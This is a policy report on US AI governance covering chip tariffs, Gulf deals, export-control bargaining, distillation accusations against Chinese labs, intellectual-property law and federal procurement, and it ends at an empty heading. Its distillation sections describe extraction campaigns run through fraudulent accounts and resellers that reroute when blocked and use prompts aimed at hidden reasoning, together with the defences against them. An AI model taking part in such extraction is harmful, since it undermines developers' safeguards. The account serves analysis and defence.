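The January tariff has cost American AI developers very little because it exempts chips used in the United States for data centers, research, startups, repairs, the public sector, consumer products and civil industry. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reports that $143.2 billion worth of computer processing units entered the country in the first half of 2026 while paying little or no tariff. Developers do face some extra paperwork, since importers have to declare whether their goods qualify, although the instructions did not specify what proof they need. Other section 232 tariffs cover steel, aluminum and copper, which data centers also use.

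Hsiao credits the data-center exemption for this outcome, but the technical bands matter at least as much. Blackwell chips are outside both bands, so importers of Blackwell servers don't need the exemption. Ending it would raise costs for American buyers of the H200 and MI325X but wouldn't affect most new AI hardware unless Trump also widened the bands.

Trump has reserved the right to expand the chip tariff. His proclamation describes a second phase, after trade negotiations, with "significant" tariffs on chips, chipmaking machines and products that contain chips. Companies that invest in American chip production could receive relief. Commerce also had to report to Trump by July 1 on the market for data-center chips, so that he could decide whether to change the tariff. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) says Commerce had not published that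 report by late August. At about the same time, Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers* covered a report that the data-center exemption might be removed.

A broad tariff would be expensive. At 25 percent, imports on the scale of early 2026 would incur about $36 billion in tariffs every six months:

$143.2 billion × 0.25 = $35.8 billion

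The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, estimated that applying the tariff to data centers would cost the American economy about $90 billion a year and eliminate 243,000 jobs. Stan reports that the association also expected companies to cancel, delay or move abroad about $450 billion of planned capacity. Its members would pay the tariff, so they have an interest in a high estimate, but $90 billion is believable because the tariffs alone would come to $72 billion a year. The tariff would also reduce the American lead in computing power that export controls are meant to protect.

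Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on September 2 that he was working on a "targeted" policy under which companies that produce in the United States would pay nothing and those that don't build there should expect tariffs, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). For TSMC, the threat of a tariff may therefore matter more than the tariff itself. In January 2026 the Commerce Department announced a deal under which Taiwanese chipmakers that build American factories could import chips free of section 232 tariffs, up to a multiple of the new factories' capacity. More production in Arizona would put more of the supply chain under direct American authority, but it would not affect what anyone does with the chips.

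### Chips in return for promises

The Gulf states want advanced chips in larger numbers than the United States would once have let them buy. The May 2025 agreement with the United Arab Emirates allowed for 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, while the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have limited most countries to about 50,000 H100s in total through 2027.

In return, according to the White House, the Emirates committed to build or finance American data centers at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. They also agreed to bring their national security rules closer to Washington's and to guard against diversion. Two months earlier they had promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. That would take about a quarter of the UAE's economic output each year, so the full sum is doubtful. A ten-year pledge is also hard to use as leverage, because the chips arrive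 long before anyone can tell whether the investor has kept it.

Washington has been slower to supply chips than the headline figure implied. In November 2025, six months after the agreement, the Commerce Department authorized chips equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s for G42, an Emirati AI company, and the same number for Humain, its Saudi counterpart. G42's allowance was 7 percent of the annual figure, although American cloud companies operating in the Emirates were to receive most of the 500,000 and needed their own licenses. An authorization is also only permission to ship. Even so, 35,000 chips with the TPP of a Blackwell B200 would have exceeded the old quota for the entire country:

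35,000 × 36,000 = 1.26 billion TPP, compared with 790 million

Commerce attached security and reporting requirements to both authorizations. The announced conditions concern who gets the chips and where the chips and money go. None requires testing models trained in Abu Dhabi for dangerous abilities. Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 in 2024 came closer to such a requirement, because the companies gave both governments a binding assurance that they would develop and deploy AI responsibly. But that standard is vague, and the companies did not publish a list of tests that a model must pass.

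A chip license could include such a test. BIS already restricts who may receive the weights of models that Chinese buyers train on licensed H200s, so it evidently thinks it can attach conditions to models as well as hardware. A Gulf buyer with few other sources of advanced chips might well accept a testing requirement. American cloud companies would object if the US government imposed stricter requirements on them in Abu Dhabi than in Texas.

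The American AI Exports Program would offer whole systems to many more countries. Trump created it in July 2025 through the executive order *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. Groups of companies propose packages that combine chips, data centers, models and applications, and the government can support the ones it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. Each package must include security and cybersecurity measures for its models, which could make it harder to steal weights or tamper with a system. The order does not require companies to test whether the models themselves are dangerous.

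Buyers of a package with a hosted model would also depend on the US government's continued permission, as the June 2026 order against Anthropic showed. Promising uninterrupted access might make the packages more attractive, but it would weaken the government's power to act against a dangerous model.

### Export controls as bargaining items

China has its own chokepoint because it refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, weapons and chipmaking machines. After the United States raised tariffs in April 2025, China began requiring licenses to export seven of these metals, and manufacturers elsewhere soon ran short of magnets. The US administration had restricted the H20 in April as a security risk. When it promised in July to license the chip again, Lutnick said that it had put the chip "in the trade deal with the magnets."

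The rule on affiliates followed the same course. The Entity List names particular organizations, so a listed company can use a subsidiary that BIS has not named. On September 30, 2025, BIS automatically extended the list's restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by listed companies. Their stakes are added together, so the rule covers a supplier that is 30 percent owned by one listed company and 25 percent owned by another.

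Nine days later China announced much broader controls on rare earths. They would have covered foreign-made products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value, an approach similar to the American foreign direct product rule. Officials would also have reviewed exports for advanced chips and AI with military uses case by case. Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to a truce at the end of October. China suspended the new controls for a year, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) did the same for the affiliates rule from November 10.

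BIS was due to restore the rule on November 10, 2026. A summit in Washington that September had extended the truce for only a short time, according to CNA's *Five takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi in Washington* (2026). Four days before the suspension was due to end, BIS filed *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), which extended it to January 10, 2027. BIS gave no reason for the new date in the notice, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the truce.

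BIS expected the one-year suspension to reduce license applications by only 245. That number understates the rule's reach, because many suppliers would drop a customer instead of applying. The suspension makes more work for BIS, which has to find and list affiliates one at a time, as it did with Megaspeed's. Exporters have to prepare for a rule that may return in January or disappear in the next deal.

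Washington has not paused every control for the truce. The Bureau of Industry and Security released its rule on renting chips on November 15, four days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against what the two sides had agreed. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), but neither ministry said what it would do.

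The Shenzhen meeting was friendly, but disputes over AI chips and export controls continued, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counted the new chip restrictions among the threats to the truce.

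China could respond by tightening its rare-earth licenses again, which would hurt many American industries at once. It could also restrict Nvidia further. In September 2025 its market regulator accused Nvidia of breaking antitrust law over an earlier acquisition, and the White House said China agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies as part of that autumn's truce. Blocking Nvidia's chips would hurt Beijing less than it appears, since it already wants companies to buy from Huawei.

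A government that gives up a weak restriction for something valuable has made a good trade, and restoring the supply of magnets was worth a lot to American manufacturers. But if the United States trades away a restriction it has described as essential to security, China learns that pressure works, and allies such as the Netherlands have less reason to accept losses for the sake of similar restrictions.

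### Blocking foreign models at the border

The United States can restrict foreign technology coming in as well as American technology going out. A 2019 executive order on the technology supply chain lets the Commerce Department block transactions in information and communications technology from companies controlled by a "foreign adversary", such as China or Russia. The department must first find that the transaction poses an undue or unacceptable risk. In 2024 it used this power to ban the sale of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. In January 2025 it issued a rule restricting Chinese and Russian software and hardware in internet-connected cars.

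A Chinese AI service would fit the same pattern. Commerce could stop American companies from offering DeepSeek's app or from building a Chinese developer's hosted model into their products. In the summer of 2026 some officials suggested restricting Chinese open models too, but their suggestions had no legal force. The draft measure that Stan mentions would ban Chinese equipment in data centers, not Chinese models. Agencies do not need these powers to ban Chinese models on government devices, because they can decide what their own staff use.

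A ban on downloading weights would face a legal obstacle that a ban on cars does not, because the 2019 order relies on the same statute as sanctions and is subject to the same protection for "informational materials." In 2020 two federal judges blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on the Chinese video app TikTok, partly because of this protection. A judge might not extend it to weights, which are less like ordinary information than videos are. Commerce would have a stronger case against a paid service that sends Americans' data to servers in China, because it could point to a risk that has little to do with the content of the model's answers.

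## What does intellectual property law do to AI developers and their imitators?

AI developers are on both sides of intellectual property disputes. They want to stop rivals from training on their models' answers, and they defend their own training on books, articles and code that other people wrote. Disputes over model answers affect how quickly imitators gain a frontier model's abilities, and disputes over training data affect the cost of building a frontier model.

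### How distillation works

Distillation originally trained a small "student" model to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model gave to each possible answer. A rival using a hosted model usually sees only the answers. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that the rival therefore trains its student on those answers or has the teacher grade the student's work.

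In a small example described in 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a second OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, found this case among more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because a developer pays for a difficult answer once and can train on it many times.

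Buying a model's answers costs much less than the research that produced the model. At GPT-6 Astra's list price of $50 per million output tokens, ten billion tokens of answers would cost $500,000.

Distillation is legal in itself, and developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. Some use it on competitors' models. Elon Musk testified in 2026 that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models (Tishler, 2026, *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*). American developers object mainly to rivals who distill their models on a large scale, against the terms of service and through false accounts.

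### The accusations against six Chinese companies

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of "industrial-scale" distillation in a joint advisory. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that Moonshot allegedly distilled 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.

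The companies allegedly sent requests through fake accounts, cloud providers and resellers that removed identifying details. When a provider blocked one route, the operators' systems switched to another. The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that awareness is a weaker claim than direction. The agencies also objected that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure leaves out the cost of distilled data, but DeepSeek had already said that the figure covered only the final training run.

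The most detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the outcome. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three laboratories. MiniMax had over 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek 150,000. Anthropic later accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a larger campaign, with 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, 2026, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Over those 45 days, the average account was not especially busy:

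28,800,000 ÷ 25,000 ÷ 45 ≈ 26 exchanges a day

An account used for unauthorized distillation can be hard to spot because a programmer could easily send as many prompts. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution compared the search to looking for "needles in an enormous haystack", Michigan Public (2026) reports. Anthropic therefore looked for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronized timing and thousands of nearly identical prompts. It also matched some account data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

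This is good evidence of who asked the questions, although Anthropic did not publish the records behind it, but weaker evidence of what the answers contributed, because Anthropic cannot see its rivals' training runs. On July 22 the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). But Fable 5 had been available for less than a month in total because of the June shutdown, so its answers could have affected little more than the last stages of K3's training.

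A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the advisory as an attack on China's AI development. Chinese officials had given a fuller defense in July, when American and Chinese regulators met in Chengdu. According to a US official, they called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitment.

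### How much of China's progress comes from distillation?

The same US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) came close to Washington's view, finding that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models.

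Sokhansanj doubts this because DeepSeek makes some of China's best models yet had far fewer exchanges with Claude than MiniMax did. But the comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because Anthropic could count only the traffic it detected on its own models, and the agencies say DeepSeek also drew on Grok 4 and several versions of ChatGPT and Gemini.

A rough calculation shows that the official's claim is at least possible. Suppose that distillation cuts the compute a developer needs threefold, in line with Epoch AI's tentative estimate, and that effective compute grows ninefold a year. Losing access to distillation would then set a developer back by:

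ln 3 ÷ ln 9 = 0.5 years

That is about as long as the whole measured lag. But the threefold saving is an assumption, and a developer that lost this source of data could partly replace it with data of its own.

Better defenses against distillation are beginning to provide a test of how much it matters. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters, in November but delayed it. A person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Z.ai still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month. One anonymous account of one delay can't settle the dispute, but it is more direct evidence than a count of exchanges.

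### Legal claims against a distiller

American developers have five possible grounds for a lawsuit, none of them written for distillation:

| Legal ground | What the developer has to prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The defendant accepted the terms of service, broke them and caused a loss | Copyright law may override the terms |
| Trade secrets | The defendant took valuable secret information by improper means | Any customer can get the answers |
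| Copyright in outputs | The developer owns the answers and the defendant copied them | A machine cannot be an author |
| Computer misuse | The defendant got past an access restriction and, in most civil suits, caused at least $5,000 in losses | Breaking the terms of service is generally not enough |
| Patents | The defendant used a patented invention in the United States | Distillation need not use one |

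OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms both restrict the use of answers to build competing models, so a contract claim seems the simplest option. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, found that no developer had sought damages or a court order for a breach of such terms, and they doubt that the terms would hold up. Federal copyright law deliberately leaves some material free to copy, and it preempts state-law claims that would protect that material anyway.

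Federal appeals courts disagree about when copyright law preempts a contract claim. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a software license, reasoning that a contract, unlike copyright, binds only the people who agree to it. But in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the Second Circuit held that copyright law preempted a claim by Genius, a website that transcribes song lyrics. Genius did not own the lyrics and tried to use its terms of service to stop Google from copying the transcriptions. An AI developer suing over copied answers would be in a similar position, though a customer's promise to pay makes preemption less likely.

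Even valid terms of service bind only those who accepted them. If a reseller opens accounts and passes the model's answers to a Chinese laboratory, the developer may have a contract claim against the reseller but not against the laboratory. Judges may also refuse to enforce a term whose only purpose is to prevent competition.

Trade-secret law does not depend on a contract. A model's weights and training methods clearly qualify as secrets, but a distiller gets only the model's answers, and studying a product that anyone can buy is usually legal reverse engineering. Tishler thinks a court could still rule against distillers by following *Compulife v. Newman* (2020). In that case, the defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. The Eleventh Circuit held that taking so many could be improper even though anyone could look up a single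 quote.

Sokhansanj considers such a claim very unlikely to succeed, and has the better argument. Compulife's quotes came from an existing database, so a bot could reconstruct a large part of it by requesting quotes. A language model writes a new answer to each prompt, and the distiller ends up with weights that differ from the original model's. The developer's case would be stronger if the distiller obtained reasoning that the developer hides from customers, as the agencies accuse MiniMax of doing. However, some prompts ask the model to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer. The model then writes a new explanation, which may reveal nothing of the hidden reasoning.

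Courts have barely tested these arguments. In February 2025 the medical AI company OpenEvidence accused a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical, of using manipulative prompts to extract trade secrets from its model. It also claimed breach of contract and unauthorized computer access, according to the Rutgers Institute for Information Policy and Law. Sokhansanj mentions a jailbreaking suit that included a trade-secret claim and settled before the court reached the merits.

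Copyright and patents offer developers less protection against distillation. A federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that American copyright requires a human author, and a developer does not write its model's answers. A patent on a training method would help the developer only if the distiller used that method, and a US patent generally does not cover training in China. Sokhansanj notes that frontier developers have not claimed that distillation infringes their patents.

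Computer-misuse law is more promising because it concerns how the distiller gained access to the model. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to access information do not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. Under that rule, a paying customer who trains a model on the answers would probably not violate the Act. A company that opens false accounts after a ban is more likely to be liable, because the Ninth Circuit held in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) that a company violated the Act when it kept collecting data after Facebook had told it to stop and blocked its IP address. That ruling gives developers a reason to send written warnings and keep records of every ban.

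Whichever law a developer uses, it may also have to show that answers from its model were used to train the rival's. A defendant could say it used them only to check its own system. Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, propose a statistical test that involves training one group of models on reasoning from the developer's model and another on independent reference answers, then checking which group the suspect model resembles more. Such a test could support a case, but the internet now contains so much AI-written text that a model may pick up another model's habits without deliberate copying.

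### Reaching a developer in China

An American court can often hear a case against a foreign company that used American servers. If the company doesn't appear, the court can rule against it by default, but the developer that sued still has to collect the money. Chinese courts have enforced a few American commercial judgments, though no treaty obliges them to. Alibaba has more to lose than most Chinese developers because it lists its shares in New York and runs data centers in the United States. A laboratory with no American assets could ignore a judgment.

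In *Motorola Solutions v. Hytera* (2024), a federal appeals court let Motorola use trade-secret law to recover Hytera's profits from sales outside the United States. Engineers had taken Motorola's documents and source code to Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios. The court allowed the recovery partly because Hytera had marketed the radios at American trade shows. A court would have fewer profits to award if the company being sued gave its AI model away.

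A developer might instead sue American businesses that use the distilled model. Trade-secret law applies to people who knew, or had reason to know, that someone had obtained a secret improperly. A startup that downloaded Kimi K3 before the White House's accusation could plausibly plead ignorance, but one that did so afterward would have a harder time. What these businesses knew would matter only if a court first accepted that distillation takes a secret.

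Sanctions would avoid the problem of collecting a court judgment. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* in the U.S. House of Representatives on April 15, 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later. The bill would require assessments of extraction attacks and a public list of those responsible, and would authorize sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) supports the bill's aim but recommends changes to protect legitimate research. Penalties for illicit extraction were still only a recommendation when the House Homeland Security Committee reported on November 20.

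*AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Washington policy institute IAPS, suggests two existing tools. The first, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, punishes significant theft of trade secrets, so the government would face the same doubt about whether distillation takes trade secrets. The second is the Entity List, to which BIS can add a company with only reasonable cause to believe that it threatens American security or foreign policy interests.

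An interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026) in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that BIS had listed nobody over distillation by mid-October. The November listing of Alibaba's Apex was over chips, not distillation.

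Adding a developer to the Entity List would not stop it from querying other companies' models. BIS listed Z.ai in January 2025, and the agencies accuse the company of extracting billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. The list restricts exports, and *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, as saying that querying a model "is not exporting the model". The shutdown of Fable in June rested on the opposite view, which no court has tested.

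Developers can act faster than courts. Anthropic has built classifiers to detect distillation and shares warning signs with competitors and cloud providers. In October it introduced a feature that stops users from editing a conversation's history to extract reasoning. A bipartisan bill would have NIST, the federal standards agency, help with such defenses (Johnson 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The agencies' advisory suggests that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. This could spoil the distillers' training data, but customers wrongly suspected of distillation would also get worse answers without being told why.

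### When employees take secrets

Trade-secret law works much better when an employee copies files. Prosecutors can show which documents left the company, and the defendant is often in the United States. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) mentions the 2024 indictment of former Google engineer Linwei Ding. He had uploaded more than a thousand confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centers to a personal account while secretly working with two Chinese companies. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

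A company that hires someone who took a competitor's trade secrets is harder to hold responsible than the person who took them. xAI accused OpenAI of benefiting from secrets taken by departing xAI employees. Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims because xAI had alleged nothing about OpenAI's own conduct, such as encouraging the thefts. Companies can learn a good deal from each other's former staff without legal risk, as long as nobody brings files or asks for them.

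### Is training on copyrighted works legal?

Developers who complain of distillation face a similar complaint from the writers, publishers and artists whose work they used without permission. Most American developers rely on fair use, a rule that allows some unlicensed copying. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original.

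Two federal judges in California applied this test to language models in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, because the model learned from them to produce something different. He also allowed Anthropic to scan print books it had bought. But Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies to keep in a permanent library, and he ruled that this was not fair use.

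Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against 13 authors, but only because they had presented too little evidence of harm. He thought training on books without permission would often be illegal, since a model can produce so many competing books that human authors sell fewer. Alsup had rejected this market dilution argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write creates competition. Chhabria replied that a child cannot flood a market the way a machine can. If appeals courts adopt Chhabria's view, developers will probably need licenses for many books.

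The first appellate ruling on AI training left this open. ROSS Intelligence had used summaries of court decisions from Westlaw, a legal research service, to train a competing search tool. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit ruled that this was not fair use, but it distinguished the tool from generative AI, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). AI developers cannot use the same reasoning against distillers, who also copy in order to compete, because Westlaw had a copyright in its summaries and an AI developer has none in its model's answers.

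The largest remaining case combines suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft in a New York federal court. The Authors Alliance noted in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026) that it was still pending in November. The New York Times alleges that OpenAI's models can reproduce its articles almost word for word, which was not an issue in Alsup's case. It has also asked the court to order the destruction of models trained on its work. Unlike damages, which would only cost a developer money, such an order could set it back by months.

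### The European opt-out

The European Union has no general fair-use rule, but its 2019 copyright directive permits text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. Research organizations can mine anything they can lawfully access. Companies can too, unless the rightsholder has opted out, and opt-outs for online material should be machine-readable. A European developer can therefore, in principle, check for an opt-out before it copies, rather than learning whether its copying was legal after years of litigation, as an American developer does.

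The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs and to publish a summary of their training data. Its preamble says the copyright policy should apply wherever the training took place, so a developer cannot escape the duty by training in Japan or Singapore, whose laws are more permissive. But a policy does little for an author who opted out after a developer had already copied their work.

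A German judgment shows that the exception also has limits. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT could reproduce in response to simple prompts. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court, a court of first instance, ruled for GEMA. It held that a model contains a copy of any text it has memorized, and that the mining exception covers copies made for analysis but not copies that remain in the weights. If higher courts accept the ruling, developers could be liable for the model itself as well as for its training, and anyone who distributes an open-weight model in Germany might be distributing illegal copies.

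### What did the Anthropic settlement change?

Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over its pirated library. American law allows damages of $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. The final list in the case contained 482,460 books, so the possible total ranged from about $362 million to $72 billion. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval in July 2026. Before lawyers' fees, this came to:

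$1,500,000,000 ÷ 482,460 ≈ $3,109 per book

The settlement cost Anthropic less than four months' revenue, based on its August 2025 statement that revenue was running at more than $5 billion a year. That was a heavy payment for a company still losing money, but Anthropic had just raised $13 billion from investors. Its revenue then grew quickly. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026) puts the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI at about $100 billion a year by July 2026.

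The settlement mostly raised the cost of what Anthropic had already done. Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files but did not have to withdraw or retrain any model. It had begun buying and scanning millions of print books in 2024, before the authors sued, and Alsup found that method legal. If buying and scanning a used copy cost $20, the books on the list would have cost less than $10 million. Developers therefore have a strong reason to avoid pirated copies but little reason to train on fewer books.

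Paying every rightsholder at the settlement's rate would cost far more. At about 133,000 tokens each, the 482,460 books in the settlement contain 64 billion tokens. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on 15.6 trillion tokens, about 240 times as many. At the same price per token, that training data would cost about $365 billion. A normal license would cost much less than damages for piracy, and the owners of much of the web would receive very little, but the figure explains why developers fight so hard for fair use.

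### Licenses and smaller developers

Some developers pay for material even though they claim a right to use it. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, the Journal's owner, could be worth more than $250 million over five years. Reuters reported the same year that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year, and the Journal later put Amazon's payments to The New York Times at $20 million to $25 million a year. In 2024 HarperCollins offered some authors $2,500 per book for a three-year AI license, with an equal amount going to the publisher.

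These deals do not prove that training requires a license. Several also give the developer new articles as they appear, or the right to display them in a chatbot's answers. The deals may still affect the law, because a market for licenses makes it easier to argue that unlicensed copying causes a loss. Alsup and Chhabria rejected that argument as circular, since authors lose license fees only if they were entitled to them. Judge Stephanos Bibas accepted a version of it in his 2025 trial ruling against ROSS, when he considered the effect on a potential market for AI training data.

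Critics argue that licensing costs favor large developers, and the size of the payments supports their argument. A payment of $50 million a year is minor for OpenAI but could use up a startup's entire budget. Litigation can also exhaust a small company's money before a court rules. ROSS shut down in 2021 because it could not afford to keep operating during the Westlaw lawsuit, more than five years before the appeal ended. Collective licenses with fees based on revenue would reduce large developers' advantage, as would a clear rule that lets small companies predict what they owe.

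The effect on competition also depends on how a small company builds its product. Many startups build on an open-weight model instead of training one from scratch. The model's developer has already dealt with the training data, by paying for it, relying on fair use or taking the legal risk. Since many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, higher copyright costs in the United States might lead more American startups to use models like Qwen and Kimi.

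## What can a government demand as a customer?

The US government has used its purchasing power to demand politically neutral AI models and to protect its data. The Pentagon has also used that power against Anthropic's safety limits, and the dispute led to two very different court rulings.

### From executive order to contract

A purchasing condition binds a vendor only once it is in a contract. First, the president signs an executive order instructing federal agencies. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees those agencies for the White House, then adds details and deadlines in a memorandum. Agencies turn the memorandum into standard clauses, and their contracting officers put the clauses into contracts. An agency can then demand documents to check compliance, and can terminate the contract if the vendor doesn't comply.

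In July 2025 President Trump used procurement to set rules on "unbiased AI". His Executive Order 14319 limits agencies to language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality", as Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) explains. Truth-seeking means giving accurate answers and admitting uncertainty. Neutrality means that developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. If an agency terminates a contract because the vendor broke these rules and failed to fix the problem, the vendor must pay for removing its model.

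OMB followed in December with *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Any new solicitation or order for a language model must include "contractual requirements addressing compliance with the Unbiased AI Principles". Agencies should also amend existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before they use an option to extend one. They had until March 11, 2026 to update their procedures. The Department of Energy (2026) sent the requirements to its contracting staff in May, ten months after Trump signed the executive order.

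Vendors can meet most of these requirements with paperwork, such as a usage policy and a model card, which describes how a model was built and tested. Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025) reports that OMB told agencies not to demand sensitive technical data such as model weights. This protects trade secrets, and an agency would learn little about a model's politics from its weights. It would learn more by asking the model questions, but officials would then have to decide whether an answer about immigration, for example, was inaccurate, partisan or just unwelcome, and two agencies could easily disagree.

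Two earlier memoranda, from April 2025, cover more ordinary risks. One tells agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, for example in decisions about benefits or medical care. The other, on purchasing, requires contracts to bar vendors from training their public models on nonpublic government data without permission, and it tells agencies to avoid depending on a single vendor. Neither requires developers to test whether their models could help someone make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, so federal purchasing rules mostly leave these dangers, which release rules address, to other parts of government.

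### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates terms with thousands of vendors on behalf of other agencies, so one of its clauses can affect much of the federal market. On March 6, 2026, it published a draft clause for AI, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The draft gave the government an irrevocable license to use a vendor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". It also overrode conflicting commercial terms, including vendors' safety policies, according to Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*. The Pentagon had broken with Anthropic over a similar demand a week earlier, and the draft would have extended that demand to civilian agencies' contracts.

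The draft also made contractors responsible for companies they did not control. Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have to certify that the developer of the underlying model complied with the whole clause, even though its only agreement with the developer was a set of standard online terms it could not negotiate.

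Another provision prohibited AI components "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities". Read literally, this would exclude a French model as well as a Chinese one, and perhaps common open-source software with foreign authors. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), which represents contractors, objected to it and also asked GSA to exempt incidental uses of AI, such as features embedded in ordinary commercial software.

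GSA conceded several points in its revised version of June 17, which covers only language models and drops the sweeping license, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). It also protects trade secrets, caps what a vendor would pay to remove a system, and requires written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination for cause. The clause was still a proposal on July 20, when Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) described it in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*.

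### Chinese models on government devices

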